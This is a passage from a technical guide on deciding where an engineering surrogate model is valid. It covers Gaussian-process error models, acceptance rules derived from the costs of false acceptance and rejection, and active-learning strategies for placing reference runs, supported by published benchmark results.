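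Surrogates that are themselves Gaussian processes are less prone to this problem. Their prior standard deviation reflects the spread of their outputs, which may be 30 °C for a motor temperature. Far from the training data, a standard deviation of 30 °C and a tolerance of 5 °C give an 87% probability that the surrogate is invalid. An error model's prior reflects the spread of the discrepancies, which is much smaller and often close to the tolerance.

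One remedy is to set a lower limit on $s$ from engineering judgement about how wrong the surrogate could plausibly be in an untested region. Another is to average over plausible values of $s$ and the length-scale instead of fixing a single estimate, which *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling* notes can give better-calibrated intervals when data are few. However, the observed runs still determine which values seem plausible, so averaging cannot fully compensate for runs that cover only the easy part of the domain. A kernel that does not suit the discrepancy can produce misleading probabilities even close to the data.

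Another remedy is to change the prior mean. Estimating a constant mean from the data does not help, because predictions then return to the average of the discrepancies already seen. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a linear mean, which extends a trend into untested regions and may be badly wrong there. A cautious analyst could set the mean at the edge of the tolerance in the dangerous direction, which is −5 °C for the motor. The probability of invalidity far from the data would then be at least 50% for any value of $s$. This also pulls predictions between widely spaced runs towards −5 °C, so the analyst would reject the surrogate in some places where it is accurate and need more runs to show that it is valid there.

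## Setting the threshold: false acceptances and false rejections

The error model gives each input a predicted discrepancy, a standard deviation and a probability of invalidity. An engineer needs a rule to turn these into an accepted region. A more lenient rule accepts more inputs where the surrogate is invalid, and a stricter rule rejects more inputs where it is valid, so the choice depends on the consequences of each mistake.

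### Three acceptance rules

The mean rule accepts the surrogate wherever the predicted discrepancy is within tolerance:

$$|\mu(x)| \le \xi.$$

It ignores the standard deviation. Lämmle and colleagues use it for the main results of their 2024 paper.

The quantile rule accepts the surrogate wherever the probability of invalidity is at most a chosen risk level α:

$$p(x) \le \alpha.$$

Lämmle and colleagues offer this rule for safety-critical applications. They accept an input if the α-quantile of $\xi-|d|$, the tolerance minus the size of the discrepancy, is not negative. This rule is unrelated to quantile-based validation. The probability applies to one input at a time, and a guarantee for a whole region needs stronger methods.

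The margin rule adds a multiple β of the standard deviation to the predicted error and compares the sum with a limit. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, use it for robots that plan their movements with imperfect models. Their Gaussian process predicts the distance between the predicted and the actual state. A distance has no sign, so only an upper limit $d_{\max}$ matters:

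$$\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x) < d_{\max}.$$

For a normal distribution, this is the same as requiring the probability of exceeding $d_{\max}$ to be below α, where $\beta = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. Setting β to 2 gives a risk level of about 2.3%, or 97.7% confidence, which LaGrassa and colleagues round to 98%. The 95% often associated with two standard deviations is for a two-sided interval, which leaves out about 2.3% at each end.

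For a signed discrepancy, the rule becomes $|\mu| + \beta\sigma \le \xi$, and β no longer corresponds to a single risk level. Take β = 2. If the predicted discrepancy is zero and the tolerance is two standard deviations, each tail contributes 2.3% and the probability of invalidity is 4.6%. If the prediction is close to one edge of the tolerance but still two standard deviations inside it, the opposite tail is negligible and the probability is 2.3%. The quantile rule is better for signed discrepancies because it counts both tails exactly and takes little more computation.

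The original motor example, with a prior standard deviation of 5 °C, shows how the rules differ when the tolerance is 3 °C.

| Speed (thousand rpm) | μ (°C) | σ (°C) | Probability of invalidity | Mean rule | Quantile rule, α = 10% | Margin rule, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | below 0.1% | accept | accept | accept |
| 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3% | accept | accept | reject |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 39% | accept | reject | reject |
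| 3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 97% | reject | reject | reject |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 55% | accept | reject | reject |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 55% | accept | reject | reject |

The quantile and margin rules give different results only at speed 2.2, where the risk is 3%, below 10% but above 2.3%. With α set to 2.3%, they would give the same result at every speed in the table.

### Accepting a surrogate that is probably invalid

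At speeds 4 and 7, the mean rule accepts the surrogate even though the surrogate is more likely to be invalid than valid. If the predicted discrepancy is zero, the probability that the surrogate is invalid is $2\Phi(-\xi/\sigma)$, which exceeds 50% when σ is greater than about 1.48ξ. A smaller σ is enough when the predicted discrepancy is close to the tolerance ξ. For a predicted discrepancy of 0.9ξ, the probability passes 50% when σ reaches about 1.07ξ.

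The mean rule never rejects a surrogate that is probably valid. Lämmle and colleagues show that the chance of a mistake is at most 50% where the rule rejects the surrogate, but can come arbitrarily close to 100% where it accepts. Ignoring the standard deviation therefore adds only false acceptances.

The mean rule works well when σ is small compared with the tolerance across the whole domain. The probability of invalidity then rises from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow band around the validity boundary, so every reasonable rule gives nearly the same map. σ is rarely that small when an engineer has a few dozen runs in several dimensions.

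### Deriving the risk level from costs

Let $c_{FA}$ be the cost of a false acceptance and $c_{FR}$ the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the surrogate at an input with probability of invalidity $p$ has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FA}$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FR}$. Accepting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

$$p\,c_{FA} \le (1-p)\,c_{FR}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \le \frac{c_{FR}}{c_{FA}+c_{FR}}.$$

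The right-hand side is the risk level α. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this standard decision-theory result for machine learning. Solving for the cost ratio gives $c_{FA}/c_{FR} = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so every risk level implies a judgement about costs, even if the engineer did not intend one.

| Risk level α | One-sided β | Implied cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection |
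|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 9 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 19 |
| 2.3% | 2 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 999 |

In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) start with a rule for including inputs and derive the same ratio from it. They look for the region where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, which is the validity problem with one limit instead of two. Their rule includes an input if the function exceeds the threshold there with probability above $1-\alpha$. They show that no other deterministic rule has a lower expected error under the Gaussian process if false positives have weight $1-\alpha$ and false negatives have weight $\alpha$. For a risk level of 10%, those weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

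The mean rule does not correspond to any relative weighting of false acceptances and false rejections. Even an engineer who considers the two equally bad should reject the surrogate at speeds 4 and 7.

### The price of a reference run

Each cost in the formula is the extra cost of a mistake compared with the correct decision at the same input. Elkan warns that people easily get this wrong, citing a well-known data set of German loan applicants. Its published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so refusing either kind of applicant should have the same cost.

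Rejecting a surrogate is similar. The engineer runs the reference instead, at a price $C$ that does not depend on whether the surrogate was valid. Suppose that relying on an invalid surrogate causes damage $D$ and relying on a valid one costs nothing. A false rejection then costs $C$. A false acceptance costs $D-C$, because the correct decision would also have required a reference run. The risk level becomes

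$$\alpha = \frac{C}{(D-C)+C} = \frac{C}{D}.$$

If a bench test costs €500 and a ruined motor costs €5,000 (both invented figures), the engineer should accept the surrogate up to a 10% probability that it is invalid. Counting the whole €5,000 as the cost of a false acceptance, without subtracting the €500 saved on the test, would lower this threshold only slightly, to 9.1%. If the damage were only €1,000, the same mistake would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

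As a third option, the engineer can sometimes reject the surrogate's prediction and use a cautious default, such as a lower current limit, instead of running the reference model. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives thresholds for a comparable case in heart-failure prediction, where an automated system can refer doubtful cases for manual review at a fixed penalty. Its example assigns a penalty of 20 to a missed positive, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. For a surrogate, the corresponding penalties would be for a false acceptance, an unnecessary use of the default and a reference run.

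Without the reference, the engineer would accept the surrogate up to a risk of 5/25, or 20%. With it, the best policy is to accept the surrogate up to a risk of 5%, run the reference between 5% and 80%, and go straight to the default above 80%. A reference that is easy to run therefore justifies a much stricter acceptance rule. This result assumes that the reference is free of error. A single test-bench reading contains noise, but the noise changes the result little if the sensor is accurate compared with the tolerance.

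Costs can also vary from input to input. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent credit-card payment costs the bank the amount of the transaction. For a motor, an engineer could use a risk level of 20% where the magnets are cold and 1% near the temperature that damages them. The formula allows this because it applies to each input separately.

However, it treats every breach of the tolerance as equally bad. With a tolerance of 5 °C, a discrepancy of 5.1 °C counts the same as one of 20 °C. An engineer who knows how the damage grows with the discrepancy can drop the tolerance and average the damage over the error model's normal distribution. If the damage is proportional to $d^2$, for example, its expected value is proportional to $\mu^2+\sigma^2$.

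### Who can state the costs

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by the same number leaves it unchanged. The costs need not be in money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Even so, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) describes obtaining such values from experts as a task in itself.

The analyst who fits the error model should not set the risk level alone, because they usually know what a reference run costs but not what a false acceptance costs. Estimating the second cost for a motor requires data on warranty claims, safety engineers' knowledge of what happens when magnets fail on the road, and an estimate of how often a breach of the tolerance does harm. If only one breach in five ruins a €5,000 motor, the expected damage is €1,000 and the risk level rises from 10% to 50%. If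 a breach could lead to a recall costing €5 million, the risk level would be 0.01%.

Regulators tend to ask for a judgement of severity instead of a number. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a risk-informed framework for physics-based and mechanistic models. FDA slides define model risk as the possibility that a simulation leads to an incorrect decision and then to an adverse outcome. They advise manufacturers to consider both how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, from inconvenience to serious injury or death. This sensibly makes the manufacturer responsible for the judgement, but it does not produce a value of α.

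If nobody will specify how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection, an analyst can start from a proposed risk level α and ask whether the number it implies is acceptable. A team that uses 5% out of habit from hypothesis testing is treating a false acceptance as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Many teams would find 19 too low for a fault that could injure someone. The analyst can also draw the accepted region for several values of α, without refitting the surrogate, and show what each value excludes.

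Very small risk levels are hard to check. If an error model gives each of 300 test points a 0.1% probability of being invalid, the expected number of invalid points is 0.3. Finding none would be unsurprising even if the true probability were several times higher.

### Wrong probabilities

The cost formula can be relied on to give the best decision only if the probabilities are correct. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident. However, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can support the best decisions even if its probabilities are accurate only at the threshold, as long as the cases it places above and below the threshold belong there.

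Perez-Lebel and colleagues calculate that when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the expected loss is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two costs. Otherwise, the loss is zero.

Suppose a false acceptance carries a loss of 9 and a false rejection a loss of 1, so the risk level α is 10%. The error model gives a group of inputs a 4% probability of being invalid, and the rule accepts them. If 8% are actually invalid, accepting them is still right, and the wrong probability adds no loss. If 15% are invalid, accepting them adds an expected loss of (9 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.5 per input compared with rejecting them, or half the loss from a false rejection. An engineer who discovers this can correct the probabilities or lower α until the rule rejects that group. Both give the same result as long as higher stated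 probabilities go with higher observed frequencies.

Changing the threshold does not help when the error model gives the same probability to inputs with very different risks. Suppose it gives 100 inputs a probability of 8%, but the true risk is 1% for half of them and 15% for the other half. The average is correct, so a check of overall calibration would not reveal the problem. A risk limit of 10% accepts all 100 inputs, although only the safer half is actually below it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss. It could easily arise in a surrogate where a steep part of the error surface lies next to a flat one, because a kernel with a single length-scale assumes that the error varies equally fast in both.

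### Changing the tolerance after the data are in

The error model describes the discrepancy, and the analyst uses the tolerance ξ only to calculate the probability of invalidity. The analyst can therefore change ξ later without more runs or refitting the model. Lämmle and colleagues allow this but warn that after a large change the error model may be inaccurate near the new validity boundary, because their method places most runs near the old one.

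Because of this lack of data, σ is still large near the new boundary, so the quantile rule rejects many inputs there and makes the accepted region smaller than it needs to be. The mean rule does not use σ, so it draws the new boundary through an untested region with no indication that the boundary may be misplaced.

Zanette and colleagues note that engineering design usually goes through several rounds in which the threshold changes. If the engineers can name a few likely thresholds in advance, they can choose runs that are informative about all of them. Zanette and colleagues show that covering every possible threshold amounts to reducing the total standard deviation over the whole domain. An engineer with no idea of the final tolerance should therefore learn the discrepancy everywhere, but will then know less about any particular boundary from the same number of runs.

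A change in the application is a good reason to change the tolerance. For example, if the controller starts reducing the current at 137 °C instead of 140 °C, and the magnets still withstand 150 °C, the tolerance rises from 10 °C to 13 °C. It is a bad idea to raise the tolerance because the accepted region looks disappointing. In the motor example, raising it from 5 °C to 8 °C lowers the probability of invalidity at speed 4 from 30% to 9%, so the surrogate is now accepted there at a risk level of 10%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the motor. Relaxing α until the region is large enough has the same fault.

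The simplest protection is to write down ξ and α before the first run and record the reason for any later change. The FDA's framework follows a similar order. In the nine steps listed by the legal-news site Mondaq (2024), manufacturers state the context of use, assess the model risk, and then judge whether the planned evidence would be adequate before they generate it. They assess adequacy again after the study.

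### The trained-model benchmark

Lämmle and colleagues tested both the mean rule and the quantile rule on surrogates whose true valid region they could calculate. They replaced the computationally demanding reference with two standard test functions for optimisation methods. The Rosenbrock function has a long curved valley with steep sides, and the Michalewicz function is mostly flat with narrow, steep troughs. They used versions of each function with 2, 4 and 8 inputs.

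For each version, they trained four kinds of surrogate on 100 to 1,000 noisy values of the function: ridge regression (a linear method that penalizes large coefficients), support vector regression, a random forest, and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees). Some surrogates were poor. On the Michalewicz function with 8 inputs, R² was 0.11 for ridge regression, 0.10 for support vector regression, 0.31 for the random forest and 0.82 for XGBoost.

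Validating a surrogate with $n$ inputs started with $10n$ reference runs spread evenly over the domain. The adaptive method then chose $50n$ more, one at a time, where the error model was most likely to misjudge validity. This gave 120 runs for 2 inputs, 240 for 4 and 480 for 8. The runs had a little noise, with a standard deviation of at most a tenth of the tolerance. Lämmle and colleagues scored the accepted regions on 50,000 to 200,000 noise-free test points. They repeated each validation 30 times and averaged over the four kinds of surrogate.

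These are the final results of the adaptive method under the two rules:

| Function | Inputs | Precision, mean rule | Precision, α = 10% | Recall, mean rule | Recall, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalewicz | 2 | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 75.4% |
| Michalewicz | 4 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Michalewicz | 8 | 89.7% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 68.1% |
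| Rosenbrock | 4 | 96.1% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 55.4% |
| Rosenbrock | 8 | 94.5% | 98.0% | 92.1% | 53.3% |

The quantile rule raised precision in every case but lowered recall far more. On the Rosenbrock function with 8 inputs, the share of accepted points that were invalid fell from 5.5% under the mean rule to 2.0%, but the quantile rule rejected almost half of the valid region. The F1-score fell from about 93% to 65%, so anyone choosing by F1-score would prefer the mean rule.

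A risk level of 10% means that the rule accepts points with a risk of up to 10%. Most accepted points have a much lower risk, so if the probabilities are correct, fewer than 10% of them should be invalid. Precision should therefore be above 90%, and it was 94% or more in all six cases.

The stricter rule was worthwhile only if enough of the points that it rejected and the mean rule accepted were invalid. The error model gave each of these points a probability of invalidity above 10%. With 8 inputs, a rough estimate from the averages in the table is that about 18% were invalid for Michalewicz and 10% for Rosenbrock, so rejecting them was reasonable if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. With 2 inputs, only about 3% were invalid for each function. The stricter rule therefore rejected roughly 30 valid points for each false acceptance it avoided, which is too many by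 the same standard.

In two dimensions, the error model was too cautious about these points. Lämmle and colleagues also found that the error model's estimate of the misclassification rate tended to be slightly too high. They attribute differences in recall between sampling strategies to limited exploration, because the adaptive runs cluster near the validity boundary and leave σ large elsewhere.

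More runs recover some of the lost recall. On the Rosenbrock function with 8 inputs, recall at a risk level of 10% averaged 38.1% over the sequence of runs and reached 53.3% at the end. Under the mean rule, recall barely changed, averaging 91.5% and ending at 92.1%. When data are scarce, the quantile rule accepts a smaller region, which the engineer can see and can enlarge with more runs.

### Precision when most of the domain is valid

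To interpret these precision figures, an engineer also needs the valid share of the domain, $v$. Write $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall. The share of the invalid region that the method wrongly accepts is

$$\frac{|A \setminus V|}{|X \setminus V|} = R \cdot \frac{v}{1-v} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

For the Michalewicz function with 8 inputs and a risk level of 10%, the method accepts 64.8% of the valid points with a precision of 94.0%. Suppose 90% of the domain is valid, which is within the benchmark's range of 75% to 99% but is not a reported figure for this case. Out of 1,000 test points, 900 would then be valid, and the method would accept about 583 of them. At that precision, it would also accept about 37 of the 100 invalid points, or about 37% of the invalid part of the domain.

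The answer depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Assumed valid share of the domain | Share of the invalid region accepted (P = 94.0%, R = 64.8%) |
|---|---|
| 75% | 12% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 79% |

In the last row, the method accepts a larger share of the invalid region than of the valid region, so accepting points at random would do better. This happens whenever precision is below the valid share of the domain, which is the precision obtained by accepting every point.

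With a precision of 89.7% and a recall of 97.1%, a valid share of 90% would mean that the mean rule accepts slightly more than 100% of the invalid region, which is impossible. Either the average valid share in this benchmark was lower than 90%, or the averages over four different surrogates do not combine exactly. With a valid share of 80%, the mean rule would accept about 45% of the invalid region, compared with 17% for the quantile rule. These figures show the gain from the stricter quantile rule much more clearly than the rise in precision from 89.7% to 94.0% does.

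Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, generally can't be compared meaningfully between samples with different proportions of positive cases. The same applies to precision, so an engineer reporting a validation should give the share of the invalid region that the rule accepts, or at least the valid share, from which a reader can calculate it.

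## Choosing where to run the expensive reference

The accepted region depends on both the acceptance rule and where the engineer ran the reference. An evenly spread plan puts many runs where the surrogate is clearly valid or clearly invalid, and those runs hardly change the map. Active learning uses earlier results to choose each new run, usually close to the suspected validity boundary. In the published benchmarks, this improves precision modestly, but under a strict acceptance rule, random sampling often gives a larger accepted region that is about as reliable.

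### The loop

Nearly all the methods follow the same procedure:

1. Run the reference at a small set of inputs spread over the domain.
2. Fit the error model to the observed discrepancies.
3. Score a large set of candidate inputs with an acquisition function, a formula that ranks candidates for the next run.
4. Run the reference at the candidate with the best score and add the result to the data.
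5. Return to step 2, until the results satisfy a stopping rule or the budget runs out.

*Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) divides active-learning methods into four modules: the surrogate model, the technique for estimating a failure probability, the acquisition function and the stopping rule. Engineers can combine the modules freely. Someone who wants to map where a surrogate can be trusted needs an acceptance rule in place of the failure-probability estimate.

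In each round, Lämmle and colleagues draw 5,000 new candidates per input dimension, up to a limit of 50,000. Scoring them is easy because it needs only the error model's mean and standard deviation. They re-estimate the kernel's parameters after every run until they have 100 runs, then after every fourth run.

### Expected feasibility and the U-function

Reliability engineers fit a Gaussian process to the limit-state function $g(x)$ itself, which is positive where the structure is safe, and look for the boundary where $g = 0$. The fit gives a mean $\mu_g$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_g$ at each input.

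Bichon and colleagues brought Gaussian-process active learning into this field in 2008 with the expected feasibility function. It is the average of $\max(2\sigma_g - |g|,\,0)$ over the normal distribution of $g$, so an input scores well if $g$ is probably close to zero. Writing $u = \mu_g/\sigma_g$ and $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the average is

$$\begin{aligned}
EF = {} & \mu_g\,[2\Phi(-u) - \Phi(-2-u) - \Phi(2-u)] \\
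& - \sigma_g\,[2\varphi(u) - \varphi(2+u) - \varphi(2-u)] \\
& + 2\sigma_g\,[\Phi(2-u) - \Phi(-2-u)].
\end{aligned}$$

The expected feasibility is $1.22\sigma_g$ on the predicted boundary and $0.38\sigma_g$ where the predicted mean is two standard deviations from the threshold. Of two inputs on the predicted boundary, the criterion therefore chooses the one with the larger $\sigma_g$ for the next reference run.

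Echard, Gayton and Lemaire proposed a simpler score in 2011 as part of AK-MCS, a method that combines active learning, Kriging (another name for Gaussian-process regression) and Monte Carlo simulation. The score is

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu_g(x)|}{\sigma_g(x)}.$$

AK-MCS draws a large random sample of inputs, labels each one safe or failed by the sign of $\mu_g$, and runs the simulator at the input with the smallest $U$. For a normal distribution, the probability that a label is wrong is $\Phi(-U)$, so the input with the smallest $U$ has the label most likely to be wrong. The algorithm usually stops when every $U$ in the sample is at least 2, so that no label has more than a 2.3% chance of being wrong.

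This stopping rule suits simulators without noise. In a physical test, some candidate will nearly always be very close to the boundary. If its discrepancy is 0.01 °C inside the tolerance and each reading has a noise standard deviation of 0.5 °C, reaching $U = 2$ requires reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.005 °C. That would take about 10,000 readings at that input, even though a margin of 0.01 °C has no practical importance.

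Noise also affects the choice of runs. $U$ is zero on the predicted boundary whether $\sigma_g$ is large or small, so the rule can keep choosing inputs the engineer already knows well. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) uses a look-ahead version by van den Eijnden and colleagues, which scores each candidate by how much one more run there would reduce its probability of misclassification. For a Gaussian process, a closed formula avoids refitting the model for every candidate, which would be slow.

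### Straddle and level-set estimation

Computer scientists studied the same problem under the name of level-set estimation: finding where an unknown function is above a threshold $t$. Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle score in 2005,

$$\text{straddle}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - t|.$$

The score is positive when the 95% interval for the function contains the threshold. Because the score is a difference rather than a ratio like $U$, a very uncertain input can score well even if its prediction is far from the threshold.

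Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, developed this into a method that classifies inputs as it goes. It keeps an interval of plausible values for each input and narrows that interval after every run by intersecting it with the newest one. When the whole interval is above the threshold, apart from a small allowance, the method classifies the input as above. It does the same for inputs below the threshold. The next run goes to the undecided input with the greatest ambiguity,

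$$a(x) = \min\{\,\text{top}(x) - t,\; t - \text{bottom}(x)\,\},$$

where top and bottom are the ends of the interval. If the interval is simply $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$, the ambiguity equals the straddle score. The method stops when no input remains undecided, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

A disadvantage is that early classifications are final, even if the first estimate of the kernel was poor. Zanette and colleagues instead classify every input at the end, using all the data, and report that this works better in practice.

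### Two boundaries and a folded distribution

Validation has two boundaries, and its limit-state function, $g = \xi - |d|$, is not normally distributed because $|d|$ has a folded normal distribution. An engineer can still divide the mean of $g$ by its standard deviation, as Lämmle and colleagues do when they adapt $U$ for comparison. But $\Phi(-U)$ is then no longer the probability of a wrong label, and the input with the smallest $U$ is no longer the most doubtful one.

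They therefore use the misclassification probability directly. In terms of the discrepancy, their acquisition function is

$$\psi(x;\omega) =
\begin{cases}
P(|d| \ge \xi + \omega) & \text{if } |\mu| \le \xi,\\
P(|d| < \xi - \omega) & \text{if } |\mu| > \xi.
\end{cases}$$

The first line gives the probability that the surrogate is invalid by at least $\omega$ at an input the mean rule accepts. The second line gives the probability that it is valid by more than $\omega$ at an input the rule rejects. The first line is the formula for the probability of invalidity with $\xi+\omega$ as the tolerance, and the second is one minus that formula with $\xi-\omega$ as the tolerance.

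The motor example with a tolerance of 3 °C and a prior standard deviation of 5 °C shows how the scores differ. The straddle column replaces $\mu$ with $|\mu|$ and uses the tolerance as the threshold.

| Speed (thousand rpm) | μ (°C) | σ (°C) | U (smallest is best) | Straddle (°C) | ψ, ω = 0 | ψ, ω = 0.6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 1.6 | 39% | 18% |
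| 3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.30 | 7.2 | 55% | 47% |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.33 | 6.8 | 55% | 47% |

Of these five speeds, $U$ selects 2.5, which lies between the two existing runs. The other scores select speed 4 or 7, where nobody has tested the motor. At speed 7, $\Phi(-U)$ would give a 37% chance of a wrong label, but the true chance is 55% if the engineer uses the mean rule.

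The slack $\omega$ makes further runs less likely at inputs whose discrepancy is already well known. With $\omega = 0$, the score on the predicted boundary, where $|\mu| = \xi$, is 50% for any small $\sigma$. With $\omega = 0.6$ °C, the score there is 0.1% when $\sigma$ is 0.2 °C and 38% when $\sigma$ is 2 °C. Lämmle and colleagues set $\omega$ to a fifth of the tolerance in most experiments, which worked slightly better than setting it to zero.

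Each of these scores uses a single formula that fixes the balance between refining a known boundary and exploring elsewhere. In *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, Moran and Morato (2025) instead treat the two as separate objectives in a multi-objective optimisation.

### The asymmetry of the misclassification score

As the discussion of the mean rule showed, the probability of a mistake can approach 100% where the rule accepts the surrogate but never exceeds 50% where it rejects it. This affects where the runs go. If the predicted discrepancy is within tolerance, the score keeps rising as $\sigma$ grows. If the prediction is out of tolerance, the score rises at first and then falls, because a very wide distribution puts little probability on the narrow range of valid values. With $\omega = 0$, the score is highest at

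$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\xi|\mu|}{\ln\left(\dfrac{|\mu|+\xi}{|\mu|-\xi}\right)}.$$

For a tolerance of 2 °C and a predicted discrepancy of 4 °C, that is a standard deviation of 3.8 °C, and the score is only 24%. An untested input with a predicted discrepancy of zero reaches the same score at a standard deviation of 1.7 °C.

The method therefore checks doubtful acceptances before doubtful rejections. This order suits safety work, but it leaves some valid parts of the domain wrongly rejected. That probably helps explain why the method has better precision than $U$ in the benchmarks but often worse recall.

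A badly fitted error model can still make all of these scores misleading. With a tolerance of 5 °C and a prior standard deviation of 2 °C, the motor example gave a 1.2% probability of invalidity at the untested speed of 7. The loop would rarely choose a point with a misclassification score that low, so it might never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Reserving a few runs for points far from all the others would help guard against this.

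### When to stop

Lämmle and colleagues average the misclassification probability, with $\omega = 0$, over all $n$ candidates:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(x_i;0).$$

The loop stops when this average falls below a chosen limit, such as 2%, or when the budget runs out. The engineer can require the average to stay below the limit for several rounds in a row, so that one lucky fit doesn't end the loop too early. With this rule, a few candidates that lie almost exactly on the boundary don't keep the loop running, as they can when every $U$ must reach 2.

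On the trained-model benchmark, this estimate was slightly conservative, so the maps were usually a little better than estimated. Lämmle and colleagues report that Wang and Shafieezadeh found the same for the original U-function in 2019. An engineer who follows the rule will therefore tend to make a few more runs than necessary, which is safer than making too few.

The estimated misclassification probability also rose when noise made the map less accurate. In a test with two inputs, the noise standard deviation ranged from 9% to 196% of the tolerance. At the highest level, the final F1-score dropped from 0.95 to 0.58, worse than accepting the surrogate everywhere. The engineer would therefore have known from the estimate that the map was poor.

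However, an average of 2% could mean a 2% risk everywhere, or a 50% risk in one twenty-fifth of the domain and none elsewhere. The average also weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. An engineer who is mainly worried about false acceptances can average the probability of invalidity over only the accepted candidates, which gives the expected share of the accepted region that is invalid, or one minus the expected precision.

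Reliability engineers who need only an overall failure probability can stop running the reference once their estimate is accurate enough. *Yet another Bayesian active learning reliability analysis method* bases its stopping rule on the remaining uncertainty about that probability. Such a rule is less suitable for a validity map, because false acceptances in one place can offset false rejections in another when only the total is checked.

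### Tests on known error surfaces

Lämmle and colleagues first tested the strategies on mathematical functions that stood in for the discrepancy. They used the Styblinski–Tang function with 2, 4, 6 and 8 inputs, the Michalewicz function with 4 and 6, and two functions of two inputs that are popular in reliability research. As in the trained-model benchmark, each strategy had $10d$ initial and $50d$ adaptive runs for $d$ inputs, with some noise and 30 repeats. They classified inputs with the mean rule.

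The misclassification score with $\omega = 0.2\xi$ achieved an average F1-score of 76.5% over the whole sequence of runs and a final F1-score of 92%. Random sampling averaged 74.55%. The variant with two Gaussian processes averaged 75.21%, barely better than random.

A gap of two percentage points is small for a method meant to save runs. It is small partly because the average includes the early rounds, when every strategy still relies mostly on the same initial runs. Even so, these results suggest that fitting a Gaussian process to the signed discrepancy matters more than the choice of acquisition function. A strategy without a Gaussian process did far worse, with an F1-score that averaged 39% and finished at 74%. It trained a tree-based classifier on valid and invalid labels and chose the input with the least certain prediction. These labels record only whether a run was within tolerance,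 not the size of the discrepancy, which a Gaussian process can use to estimate how far away the boundary is.

### Tests on trained surrogates

The benchmark on trained surrogates gives a more detailed comparison. Under the mean rule, the final results were:

| Function | Inputs | Precision, ψ | Precision, U | Precision, random | Recall, ψ | Recall, U | Recall, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
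| Michalewicz | 2 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Michalewicz | 4 | 96.8% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Michalewicz | 8 | 89.7% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 96.1% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 95.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Rosenbrock | 8 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

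The misclassification score had the best precision in all six cases. On the Rosenbrock function with 8 inputs, 5.5% of the points it accepted were invalid, compared with 7.8% for random sampling. Its recall was lower, at 92.1% compared with 96.8%. Based on these averages, it made about 1.7 more false rejections than random sampling for each false acceptance it avoided. This is worthwhile if a false acceptance is at least twice as bad as a false rejection.

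Lämmle and colleagues also used two public data sets, where the strategies could choose only from existing measurements. On the one with nine inputs, random sampling improved the F1-score faster at first, but by the end only the misclassification score came close to matching an error model trained on all the validation data. Boundary-seeking may therefore outperform random sampling only after a few hundred runs.

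### Random sampling under a strict rule

The comparison changes when the engineer uses the quantile rule with a risk level of 10%. These are the final results for the same benchmark:

| Function | Inputs | Precision, ψ | Precision, random | Recall, ψ | Recall, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalewicz | 2 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 75.4% | 93.1% |
| Michalewicz | 4 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
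| Michalewicz | 8 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 68.1% | 93.2% |
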